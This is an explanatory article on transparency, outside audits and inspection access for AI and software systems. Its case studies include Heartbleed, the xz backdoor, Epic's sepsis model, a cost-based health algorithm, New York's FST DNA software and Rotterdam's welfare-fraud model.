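# Transparency and outside inspection of AI systems: finding design errors and earning public trust

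## What does it mean for an AI system to be open to inspection?

An AI system is open to inspection when people other than its operators can examine how it behaves, how it works or how its makers built it. Banks use AI systems to screen loan applications, employers use them to rank candidates, and online platforms use them to choose which posts people see. Supporters of inspection say it lets outsiders catch mistakes that the builders missed and gives the public a reason to trust the system. Whether it does either depends on what the operator opens and to whom, which vary widely among systems described as "open".

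The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early statement of the idea in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2011 draft chapter that Cambridge University Press published in 2014. They wrote that algorithms with a growing role in society should be "transparent to inspection" as well as powerful. They imagined a bank that uses a learned algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that discrimination is impossible because the algorithm is not given applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling, and in a test with ten applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones. Finding out why may be nearly impossible if the algorithm is a complicated neural network. But if it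 is a decision tree, which is a chain of simple tests, an auditor can follow the chain and may discover that it penalises people who were born or once lived in poor areas.

In that passage, "transparent" means that a competent person with the algorithm in front of them can follow it. The story assumes that the bank would let the auditor look. Later writers distinguish between being able to understand an algorithm and being allowed to inspect it, and they use more terms to do so.

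### Transparency, explainability and auditability

Transparency means that people outside the organisation that runs an AI system can get information about the system, how it was made and how it is used. Inspectability means that those outsiders can examine the system themselves. A company that publishes a report on its model makes the model more transparent, but a reader who cannot test any of the report's claims still has to trust the company.

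Explainability is how well a person can understand how a system arrives at its outputs. Auditability is the capacity of a system and the organisation around it to undergo an audit, which is a structured, independent examination against a stated question or standard. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, say that people often conflate transparency, explainability and auditability, and that a system can be auditable whether or not it is transparent or explainable.

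A system can easily be transparent, explainable or auditable without having the other two properties. A developer who publishes every number inside a large neural network is being very transparent, but nobody can tell from those numbers why the network rejected a particular applicant. A bank that screens applicants with a secret ten-line decision tree has a perfectly explainable system but no transparency. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, provides for audits that require little of either. It bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the auditor must at least calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each race or ethnicity, and the ratios between those rates, normally from records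 of the tool's past use. The auditor can do this without examining how the tool works, and the public gets a summary of the results.

Auditing and transparency are only partly separate, because an auditor needs material to examine. Verma and colleagues count documentation, traceable data and access to logs among the conditions of a proper audit, and transparency and explainability as aids. A firm that published all its code but kept no log of its system's decisions could leave an auditor unable to reconstruct what happened to a particular applicant.

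### Why systems are opaque

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced the opacity of algorithms to three sources. The first is secrecy. A company may withhold its methods to protect a trade secret or to stop people from getting round the rules, as spammers would if they knew exactly how a spam filter worked. The second is lack of technical skill. Reading code is a specialist skill, so a published program remains opaque to most of the people it affects. The third is the complexity of learned models. Such a model may combine thousands of inputs in ways that fit the data well but match no reasoning a person would recognise, and even its own programmers may be unable to follow it.

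Each source of opacity calls for a different remedy. A court order can end secrecy without making the contents easier to read. Expert intermediaries, such as auditors or journalists with programmers on staff, can make up for the public's lack of skill. Neither is enough to overcome complexity, which calls for either simpler models or better research tools for studying complicated ones. If the bank in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story had used a neural network, it might have been unable to answer the lawsuit even if it were willing to cooperate.

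### What an inspector can open

The usual terms for levels of access come from software and security testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and added the last row below.

| Level of access | What the inspector gets | What the inspector can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Permission to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more | Run test sets; try by hand to provoke failures |
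| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs | Use those probabilities to steer the search for failures |
| White-box | The model's internals: its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the values it computes while handling an input) | Trace which internal parts drive an output; train the model further to bring out dormant abilities |
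| Outside-the-box | What surrounds the model: training data, code, documents, logs, internal test results and staff | Trace a fault to the data or to a decision by the developers; design better-aimed tests |

Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car. Having the weights too is like also being able to examine every component of the car. The first three levels of access are cumulative, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out, but outside-the-box access is separate. An inspector may have all of a model's weights but know nothing about where its training data came from, or may read every internal document but not be allowed to query the model.

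The labels are not yet standard. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, counts training data as white-box material and logs as grey-box. Casper and colleagues would class training data as outside-the-box. They count custom fine-tuning, or further training designed by the inspector, as white-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* counts it as outside-the-box access. A reader who learns only that an audit was "white-box" therefore cannot be sure whether the auditor saw the training data. Casper and colleagues ask auditors to state their access and methods, since the results are hard to interpret otherwise.

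How open a system is to inspection also depends on how much time evaluators have. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat access to the model, information about the model and the time allowed as three separate things in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, because an evaluator can have plenty of one and little of another. For example, full access to a model's weights is of limited use to someone who has four days to study them.

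Cen and Alur go through the parts of an AI system in turn, explaining what inspectors can and cannot conclude from each. Training data can suggest a problem, such as very few examples of some group, but it cannot establish how the finished model behaves, because developers can train many different models on the same data by changing the training settings. The training procedure includes the objective, which is the quantity the system is trained to increase, and mistakes in it can be easy to see. Around 2017, one objective in Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were unusually likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. This was a design error, meaning a fault in a system's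 goal, data, code, training or assumptions about use, rather than deliberate misuse by others.

A system's architecture, without its weights, shows how its parts fit together. When the social media platform X released the outline of its recommendation system, readers learned that half of the posts a user sees come from accounts the user follows and half from elsewhere, but they could not work out which posts any given user would see. Only the trained model gives direct evidence of how the system behaves, and it does not show what the developers intended or which alternatives they rejected. How much of this information an inspector needs depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the answer differed between three auditing tasks.

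### Open to whom

Anyone with an account has black-box access to a commercial chatbot, and journalists and academics have long tested online platforms by posing as ordinary users. Vetted researchers may get more access. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, gives researchers special access to data and systems.

Cen and Alur distinguish auditors by whether the organisation being audited hired them. They call a hired auditor "external", and the contract typically fixes the scope of the work. They call an auditor the organisation did not hire, such as a regulator, a newspaper or a non-profit, a "third-party auditor". Verma and colleagues call both kinds external. Third-party auditors are freer to choose what to investigate, but often have only the access the public has, unless the law grants them more. Recent discussion of frontier AI companies, which develop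 the most capable general-purpose systems, has also considered embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. Goyal and colleagues place a few embedded evaluators with deep access at one end of a range, and many third-party auditors with more independence but less access at the other.

People affected by an AI system's decision usually want narrower information than full access to the system. A rejected borrower, for example, wants to know why the loan was refused and has little use for the model's weights. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that investors, governments, civil society groups and researchers make different decisions and so need different information, which no single report will supply. Wallace works at Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose disclosure recommendations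 the article promotes, and Allison-Hope consults for it. A system can also be fully open to one party and closed to the rest. If a bank shows everything to its regulator and nothing to its customers, the customers have to rely on the regulator's judgment of the bank.

### Open weights and fully open models

Some developers publish their models. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which amounts to public white-box access. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most public models called "open source" are only open-weight. For example, the American company Meta releases Llama's weights and the code for running it under a restrictive licence, but withholds the training code.

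The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. The definition requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers can withhold data they have no right to share if they describe it completely. A model can therefore qualify as open source even if inspectors cannot examine some of its training data.

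*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 language model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average, and none provided the training code. The 14 open-source releases averaged 16.07, and the lowest score among them was 14, compared with a high of 10 among the open-weight releases. Part of this gap comes from the study's method, because the availability of code and data helped determine both a release's category and its score. The low open-weight scores are still informative. Disclosure also does not reliably increase over time. Meta's report on the first Llama named its data sources and their proportions, but later Llama reports contain no equivalent breakdown.

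In 2026, Swiss public institutions led by ETH Zürich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus 1.5, a fully open model. They published its weights, intermediate versions, training data, code and the charter that guides its behaviour. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Apertus 1.5* that fully open models are rare and still less capable than open-weight ones. An open model can also be part of a closed system. For example, a bank could build its loan screening on Apertus, add its own customer data and cut-off score, and publish nothing about either.

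### A worked example: the loan-screening model

Suppose a bank screens loan applications with its own model and lets an auditor examine the model in stages. The case and its numbers are invented.

The auditor begins with black-box access. She writes 1,000 fictitious applications and submits each one twice, once with an address in the Riverside district and once with one in Hillside, changing nothing else. The model approves 620 of the Riverside versions and 810 of the Hillside versions. Something about the address makes the Riverside approval rate 19 percentage points lower. She cannot tell what it is, because the bank's software turns every address into several inputs (distance to a branch, average house price, past defaults per thousand loans in the district), and from outside she can only change them all together.

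White-box access lets her change the inputs one at a time. When she gives Riverside applicants Hillside's figure for past defaults, approvals rise from 620 to 805. Equalising any other input barely changes the total, so the default figure is the main cause of the gap. The bank can reply that lenders are supposed to consider defaults, and that if Riverside borrowers default more often, the model is working as intended. She cannot refute this by examining the weights.

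With outside-the-box access, the auditor can check the training records and finds that only some of the bank's districts recorded defaults. Riverside's branches logged every one, about 100 per thousand loans. Hillside's branches sold their bad loans to a debt collector, and the database lists those loans as closed, with no default. The collector's ledger shows that Hillside's true default rate was also about 100 per thousand, so the difference the model had learned was in the districts' bookkeeping.

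The finding also changes the repair, because the bank now has to recover the missing defaults and train the model again. Deleting the default figure from the inputs, the obvious step after the white-box stage, would leave Hillside's bad loans recorded as good ones in the training data. A retrained model could then learn the same false lesson from house prices, much as the algorithm in the mortgage story used addresses as a proxy for race. The bank's own accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem if they scored the model against the same faulty records.

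### From inspection to accountability

Nothing in the example so far obliges the bank to fix the problem the auditor found. That requires accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, said the word had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

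Some scholars would drop the last condition and count explanation and debate as enough. Bovens keeps it because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from handing out information without commitment. The forum need not actually punish anyone, and the consequences can be as informal as bad publicity. On this definition, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since information can be public without any particular body having the task of examining it. The bank is transparent if it posts its training records on a website, but to be accountable it must also answer to a forum, such as a regulator that can summon its managers, question them about the missing defaults and fine them.

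One body can inspect a system and leave penalties to another. Bovens mentions audit offices that expose waste but must leave it to parliament to enforce a remedy. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) applies the same division to AI in government. An auditor with a right to see internal information can be part of a chain of accountability that ends with the public, even though the public never sees that information. Riverside's borrowers could get their loans reconsidered this way without seeing the bank's records.

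## Why would outsiders find errors that the builders miss?

The auditor in the loan-screening example found a fault that the bank's own tests could easily have missed. People who favour outside inspection give four reasons to expect more cases like this. Builders share assumptions, and sometimes have reasons not to look for faults. Outsiders use a system in more settings and languages than its builders. Builders who expect an inspection may also take more care from the start. Much of the evidence comes from ordinary software, where people have looked for mistakes in strangers' code for decades.

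### Shared assumptions

People who build a system together tend to test it for the uses they had in mind. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) explains how this habit helped to hide Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Developers mostly write tests that send a program correct input, because ordinary users rarely send anything else and complain when the results are wrong. Attackers also send incorrect input. Testing OpenSSL against other teams' encryption software would probably not have exposed the flaw, because those teams were also trying to follow the standard and had little reason to send messages that broke it. A tool that measures how much of the code the tests exercise would probably have missed it too, because Heartbleed came from a missing check and such a tool can only point to code that exists.

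In bug bounty programmes, organisations reward outsiders for reporting security flaws. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 of these programmes on the platform HackerOne. A programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many rewarded bugs, but each researcher soon found few new bugs in the same programme. Maillart and colleagues conclude that researchers complement one another, because each has particular skills and habits of mind, finds the bugs that these expose, and then struggles to find more. They advise companies to focus on recruiting new researchers rather than keeping the ones who have done well.

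The data fit this account but don't prove it. A researcher may also stop finding bugs in one programme because they have moved to a newer one where bugs are easier to find, and the study found that new programmes did draw reports away from old ones. It also looked only at outsiders, so it is more direct evidence for using a variety of reviewers than for using outsiders instead of staff.

### Reasons not to look

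A company that finds a fault in its own product may have to delay a launch, pay for repairs or explain itself to a regulator. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) warned in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that organisations may judge themselves more forgivingly than outsiders would. It also acknowledged that internal evaluators have better access to the relevant material and that their methods were more mature at the time.

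*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers and outsiders publish about seven social effects of AI models, including bias, privacy and environmental cost. The researchers scored each report from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to make sense of the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. This probably overstates the difference in effort, because the researchers searched for outside studies that evaluated one of the seven effects, whereas a developer's report scored zero on every effect it left out. The scores also cover only published evaluations, and a company may test something without publishing the result.

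Reuel and colleagues learned more about motives from ten interviews with developers. One developer said that companies often run evaluations only if they help product adoption or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies "just don't report anything". Outsiders cannot fill all of these gaps. For example, they need the developer to tell them how many people labelled the training data, and in which countries.

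### More uses and more languages

No team can test everything. A program that only adds two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, and Wheeler calculates that trying them all on one fast processor would take 13.5 sextillion years. Developers therefore have to choose what to test based on what they know. A chatbot accepts any text in any language, and a Yoruba speaker would immediately notice an insulting answer in Yoruba that a team that reads only English and French would miss.

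Outsiders examine some AI systems much more than others, however. Reuel and colleagues found that third parties mostly evaluated American models, followed by Chinese ones, probably because these are the most popular. One interviewee added that some regions have fewer resources for evaluation. The argument that outsiders find errors the builders miss is therefore strongest for widely used systems in widely spoken languages, where the builders' own coverage is also likely to be best.

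### Taking care because someone may look

The fourth argument has the least evidence behind it. The developer who said that regulation forces companies to run evaluations gives it some support, but more testing does not necessarily mean better models. BSA, a software trade group, argued the opposite to the NTIA, saying that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly and find fewer problems if they had to publish their internal assessments. BSA's members have an obvious interest in saying so, but the developers who stopped reporting their environmental impact when the subject became awkward behaved much as BSA would predict.

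BSA objects to publishing a company's own findings, which is different from letting someone else examine the system. A company that must publish whatever it finds can protect itself by not looking for faults. Not looking protects it less if an outsider will run her own tests, because she may find the faults anyway.

### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

How much an outsider adds depends on how often the insiders miss the same errors. Suppose five reviewers each catch any given error with probability 0.2, independently of one another. All five miss it with probability 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.33, so together they catch about 67% of errors.

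Now suppose that the five reviewers are colleagues and that half of all errors are invisible to insiders. Each insider catches an error in the visible half with probability 0.4, and so still catches 20% of all errors. Together they catch 0.5 × (1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>), or only 46%. The table shows what one more reviewer would add.

| Reviewer who joins the five insiders | Share of all errors caught |
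|---|---|
| Nobody | 46% |
| A sixth insider | 48% |
| An outsider who catches any error with probability 0.2 | 57% |
| An outsider who catches any error with probability 0.05 | 49% |
| A perfect reviewer who has the insiders' blind spot | 50% |

The sixth insider adds little because the first five have already caught 92% of the errors that insiders can see. The outsider has a chance at all of the remaining errors, which are 54% of the total, and catches a fifth of them. Even an outsider who catches just 3% of errors adds slightly more than the sixth insider does. But the outsider must be able to see errors that the insiders cannot. Someone with the same training and assumptions can never raise the share of errors caught above 50%, however skilled they are.

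These numbers are invented, and the outsider's advantage depends on them. If the blind spot held a tenth of errors instead of half, and each insider still caught 20% overall, five insiders would catch 64%. A sixth insider would raise this to 70% and an outsider would raise it to 72%, a difference that might not justify the trouble of bringing in an outsider. The advantage is also smaller when few insiders have looked. If the blind spot holds half the errors, a second insider raises the total from 20% to 32%, while an outsider raises it to 36%.

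The calculation assumes that the outsider is equally likely to catch every error and that all errors are equally serious, and it leaves out the burden of false alarms. An outsider without access to training data or logs will have almost no chance of catching some errors. Several outsiders may also tend to miss the same errors as one another, in which case the second and third would add less than the first.

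### Do many eyes make bugs shallow?

Anyone can read the code of open-source software, so its long history shows what happens when a system is open to all. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that with enough testers and fellow developers, almost every problem will quickly become obvious to someone.

Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure Open Source Collaboration*, tested the idea on the core of a version of the Linux operating system. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to contain a known security flaw as files that fewer had changed. In 2010 they added two more projects, the PHP programming language and the network tool Wireshark. In all three projects, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times as likely to have a flaw. Meneely and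 Williams suggested that too many developers might have been working on the same files.

This is weaker evidence against Raymond than it seems, because they counted people who changed the code, and Raymond's claim also covers people who only read or test it. Files that many people change also tend to change often, and each change can introduce a mistake. According to Meneely's 2011 thesis, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, developers had changed the vulnerable Linux files an average of 14 times and the other files four times.

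Meneely, Rodriguez Tejeda and colleagues (2014) did count reviewers in a later study of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. *An Empirical Investigation of Socio-technical Code Review Metrics and Security Vulnerabilities* covers 159,254 code reviews. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to have security flaws after release, even allowing for file size, perhaps because the project assigned more reviewers to its riskiest files. But files were less likely to have flaws if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews of security fixes, which suggests that reviewers' experience matters more than their number.

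Heartbleed is the best-known case against the maxim. A computer on an encrypted connection can check that the other is still there by sending a short message, which the receiver sends back. The sender states the message's length, and OpenSSL did not check it. An attacker could send a tiny message, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimates that the flaw affected 24–55% of popular encrypted websites. OpenSSL released the faulty code on 14 March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google discovered the flaw on 21 March 2014, and a few lines of code fixed it.

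Accounts differ on why Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years. Schneier (2014) wrote in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free but none took the time to review the code after its release. Wheeler points out that people did routinely run automated tools on OpenSSL, but its code was too complicated for most of the tools to analyze. Two groups outside the OpenSSL project eventually found the flaw. Mehta's team found it by reading the code, and twelve days later the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently, using a new extension to a tool that feeds programs malformed input. Heartbleed is therefore evidence that outsiders can find errors the builders miss, but also that they may not find them quickly.

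The discovery of the xz backdoor in 2024 owed even more to chance. Someone had planted code in xz, a compression tool included in many Linux systems, that apparently gave attackers a way into computers that accept remote logins. This was sabotage rather than a design error, but it tested whether a flaw would be caught when many people could inspect the code. Andres Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, noticed that logins were using a lot of processing power. In his report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Reading the public code would not have revealed the whole backdoor, because the script that activated it was only in the packaged releases and most of the rest was disguised as test files. Freund had access to both the packages and the public code, so he could work out what had happened,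 and he did so before most Linux distributions had adopted the affected versions.

### Why permission to look is not enough

Reviewing someone else's code takes skill and time, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Every company that relied on OpenSSL would have gained from a thorough review, whoever paid for it, so each could leave the job to the others. According to MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?*, OpenSSL had 11 developers, who donated much of their time. Its foundation had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Steve Marquess of the foundation told Communications of the ACM that visible code does not help if nobody has the time or motivation to look at it.

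Paying people to look for errors helps, but their interest fades. In the programmes that Maillart and colleagues studied, the rate of discoveries fell roughly in proportion to 1/t<sup>0.4</sup>, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, the rate in the tenth week is 40% of the rate in the first, and the rate in the hundredth is 16%. Some of the decline may be because fewer bugs remained, but researchers were also leaving for newer programmes. A developer who publishes the weights of a little-used AI model may likewise find that nobody examines it.

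### AI tools that read code

AI has made it much easier to look for errors. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the reports curl receives have changed. At first, people sent in AI-written reports about functions that did not exist and crashes that did not happen. Curl ended its bug bounty on 1 February 2026 because of the burden. The reports then came back in large numbers, but they were now of high quality. Stenberg now considers AI great at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug is a security problem. Someone has to spend hours or days assessing each report.

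Other projects have had similar experiences. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a powerful model for finding flaws in important software. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, with only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), so most of the findings had apparently not reached anyone who could fix them. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) considers some of VulnCheck's criticism a misreading of the figures, and notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own software. In a separate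 pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, thousands of raw AI findings yielded 99 checked reports for six open-source projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026).

AI reviewers also have blind spots in common. Stenberg receives duplicate reports because several people run the same tools, so ten outsiders using the same model may find little more than one would. Curl's developers use AI code analysers too. If builders and outsiders rely on the same model, the outsider starts to resemble the sixth insider in the calculation above. Attackers can use these tools as well. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves less time for repairs.

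A tool that checks only code will also miss many design errors in AI systems. The bank's loan model could have had flawless code, because the error was in its training records. An AI tool could have confirmed that error only with access to the debt collector's ledger.

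## What errors have outsiders found in decision systems already in use?

Outsiders have exposed design errors in systems used by hospitals, a crime laboratory and city governments. Some systems worked as designed but predicted the wrong thing. Others had faults in their code or training data. The errors often went unnoticed for years, and the people who found them had very different kinds of access to the systems.

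### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software, released a proprietary model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every few minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

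*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The centre was an Epic customer, so the researchers had the model's scores and the records of what later happened to each patient. They studied 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them.

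The Michigan team's main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic's information sheet had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the team measured 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients and still missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of alerts were correct, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so staff would have to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis.

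Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when. It also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who already suspected sepsis could raise the score by ordering them.

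Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same centre. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also removed predictions made after staff had ordered tests or treatment for sepsis, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Some of that last drop may be due to sparser records so early in a stay, but an alarm is most useful before the doctors have noticed anything.

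Epic disputed the 2021 study. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports the company's argument that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The number comes from the study, which counted 183 patients, 7% of the sepsis cases, whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. Singh thought Epic had used a definition of sepsis that was of little use to a hospital, but he did not accuse the company of miscalculating.

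Epic released a second version in 2022 that used an international consensus definition of sepsis. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that work on it had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study may not have prompted the change (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, after each had tuned it on its own patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and this time the results supported Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits.

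False alarms remain a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff at the four systems would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

Some American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial algorithms to choose which patients to offer them to. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Working with a large academic hospital, they obtained the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health and costs. They also knew what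 its developer had built it to predict. Outsiders rarely get all of this information, and the researchers note that without it they could only have guessed why any disparity arose.

Researchers compared 6,079 black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically enrolled anyone who scored above the 97th percentile for extra help. At that score, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify. Removing the disparity would have raised the black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

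The algorithm did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But in the United States, black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally sick white patients. In the hospital's data, black patients had 58% more active illnesses than white patients on average, but their care cost only 12% more. Even accurate cost forecasts therefore understated black patients' needs relative to white patients', and a developer who checked the forecasts only against actual costs would have seen little wrong.

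The developer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*. HealthExec reported that the researchers reduced the bias by 84% by retraining the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost. It is harder to establish how many patients benefited. Eight leading health insurers declined to comment when Scientific American asked them about the algorithm for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The published study did not name the algorithm or its developer, so patients who read about it could not tell whether their own insurer used the algorithm.

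### An undisclosed function in a DNA program

New York City's medical examiner wrote the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret mixtures of DNA from several people, such as the mixture on a gun that many people have handled. FST was a conventional statistical program with no learned model. The medical examiner's laboratory used it in about 1,350 criminal cases between 2011 and 2017.

For each of 15 locations in the genome, FST calculated how probable the observed DNA would be if the suspect had contributed to the mixture, and divided this by the probability if an unknown person had contributed instead. It then multiplied the 15 ratios together. A result above 1 supported the prosecution, and a result below 1 supported the defence. The laboratory also described the results in words for the court, calling a result between 10 and 100, for example, "moderate" support.

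For years the laboratory refused to let defence experts see the code, even under a court order to keep it secret. One group of defence lawyers tried to rebuild the program from its published description. According to an account published by CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, their version often agreed with FST but sometimes differed, and they could not tell which program was wrong. In July 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ruled that the code was relevant evidence, and the defence hired an expert to read it.

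The review uncovered a function that nobody outside the laboratory had known about. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* that it made FST drop a location from the calculation if the frequencies of the DNA variants seen there added up to 97% or more in any of four reference populations. Dropping a location has the same effect as setting its ratio to 1. Suppose that 14 locations give a combined ratio of 12 and a fifteenth gives 0.05. The full result is 0.6, which slightly favours the defendant. Without the fifteenth location, the result is 12, and the jury hears of moderate support for the prosecution.

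The laboratory had added the function in 2011, after taking FST offline for repairs within weeks of its launch. It did not tell the state commission that had approved the program. An assistant director later swore that the change did not affect the method and so did not need the commission's review. Matthews and colleagues tested this claim by running FST on the laboratory's validation samples with the function on and off. The function dropped data from 104 of the 439 samples, or 23.7%.

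The effect on the results was smaller. The researchers took 40 of the affected samples and compared each with 700 people who had not contributed to it. The function changed the verbal label in 115 of the 28,000 comparisons. Five of those changes wrongly implicated someone, but about as many went the other way, and there were 23 false inclusions both with and without the function. The false inclusions were stronger with the function, with nine rated moderate or higher instead of five. For people who had contributed, the function tended to weaken the evidence. Matthews and colleagues found no sign of a deliberate attempt to harm defendants, and describe the function as a sloppy fix for another problem.

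Judge Caproni unsealed the code in 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which published it, according to its article *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*. By then the laboratory was replacing FST with another program. In 2020 New York's highest court ruled that a trial judge should not have admitted FST results without a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted the method. Judge Fahey (2020), in *People v Williams*, wrote that it was "an invitation to bias" for the program's only developer to be its only user. The court let the conviction stand because the other evidence was overwhelming, and it did not rule that FST was unreliable. Chief Judge DiFiore agreed that a hearing was necessary but defended the laboratory, arguing that the commission and its scientific subcommittee had provided real outside oversight. Neither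 body had caught the function, because the laboratory never submitted it. Later in 2020 an appeals court threw out another conviction over FST evidence and ordered a new trial, according to the New York Appellate Digest (2020).

### Faults in the training data

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud or mistakes. The model scored each person using 315 pieces of information, including caseworkers' opinions of them, and the city called in the people with the highest scores. Rotterdam's court of audit warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year.

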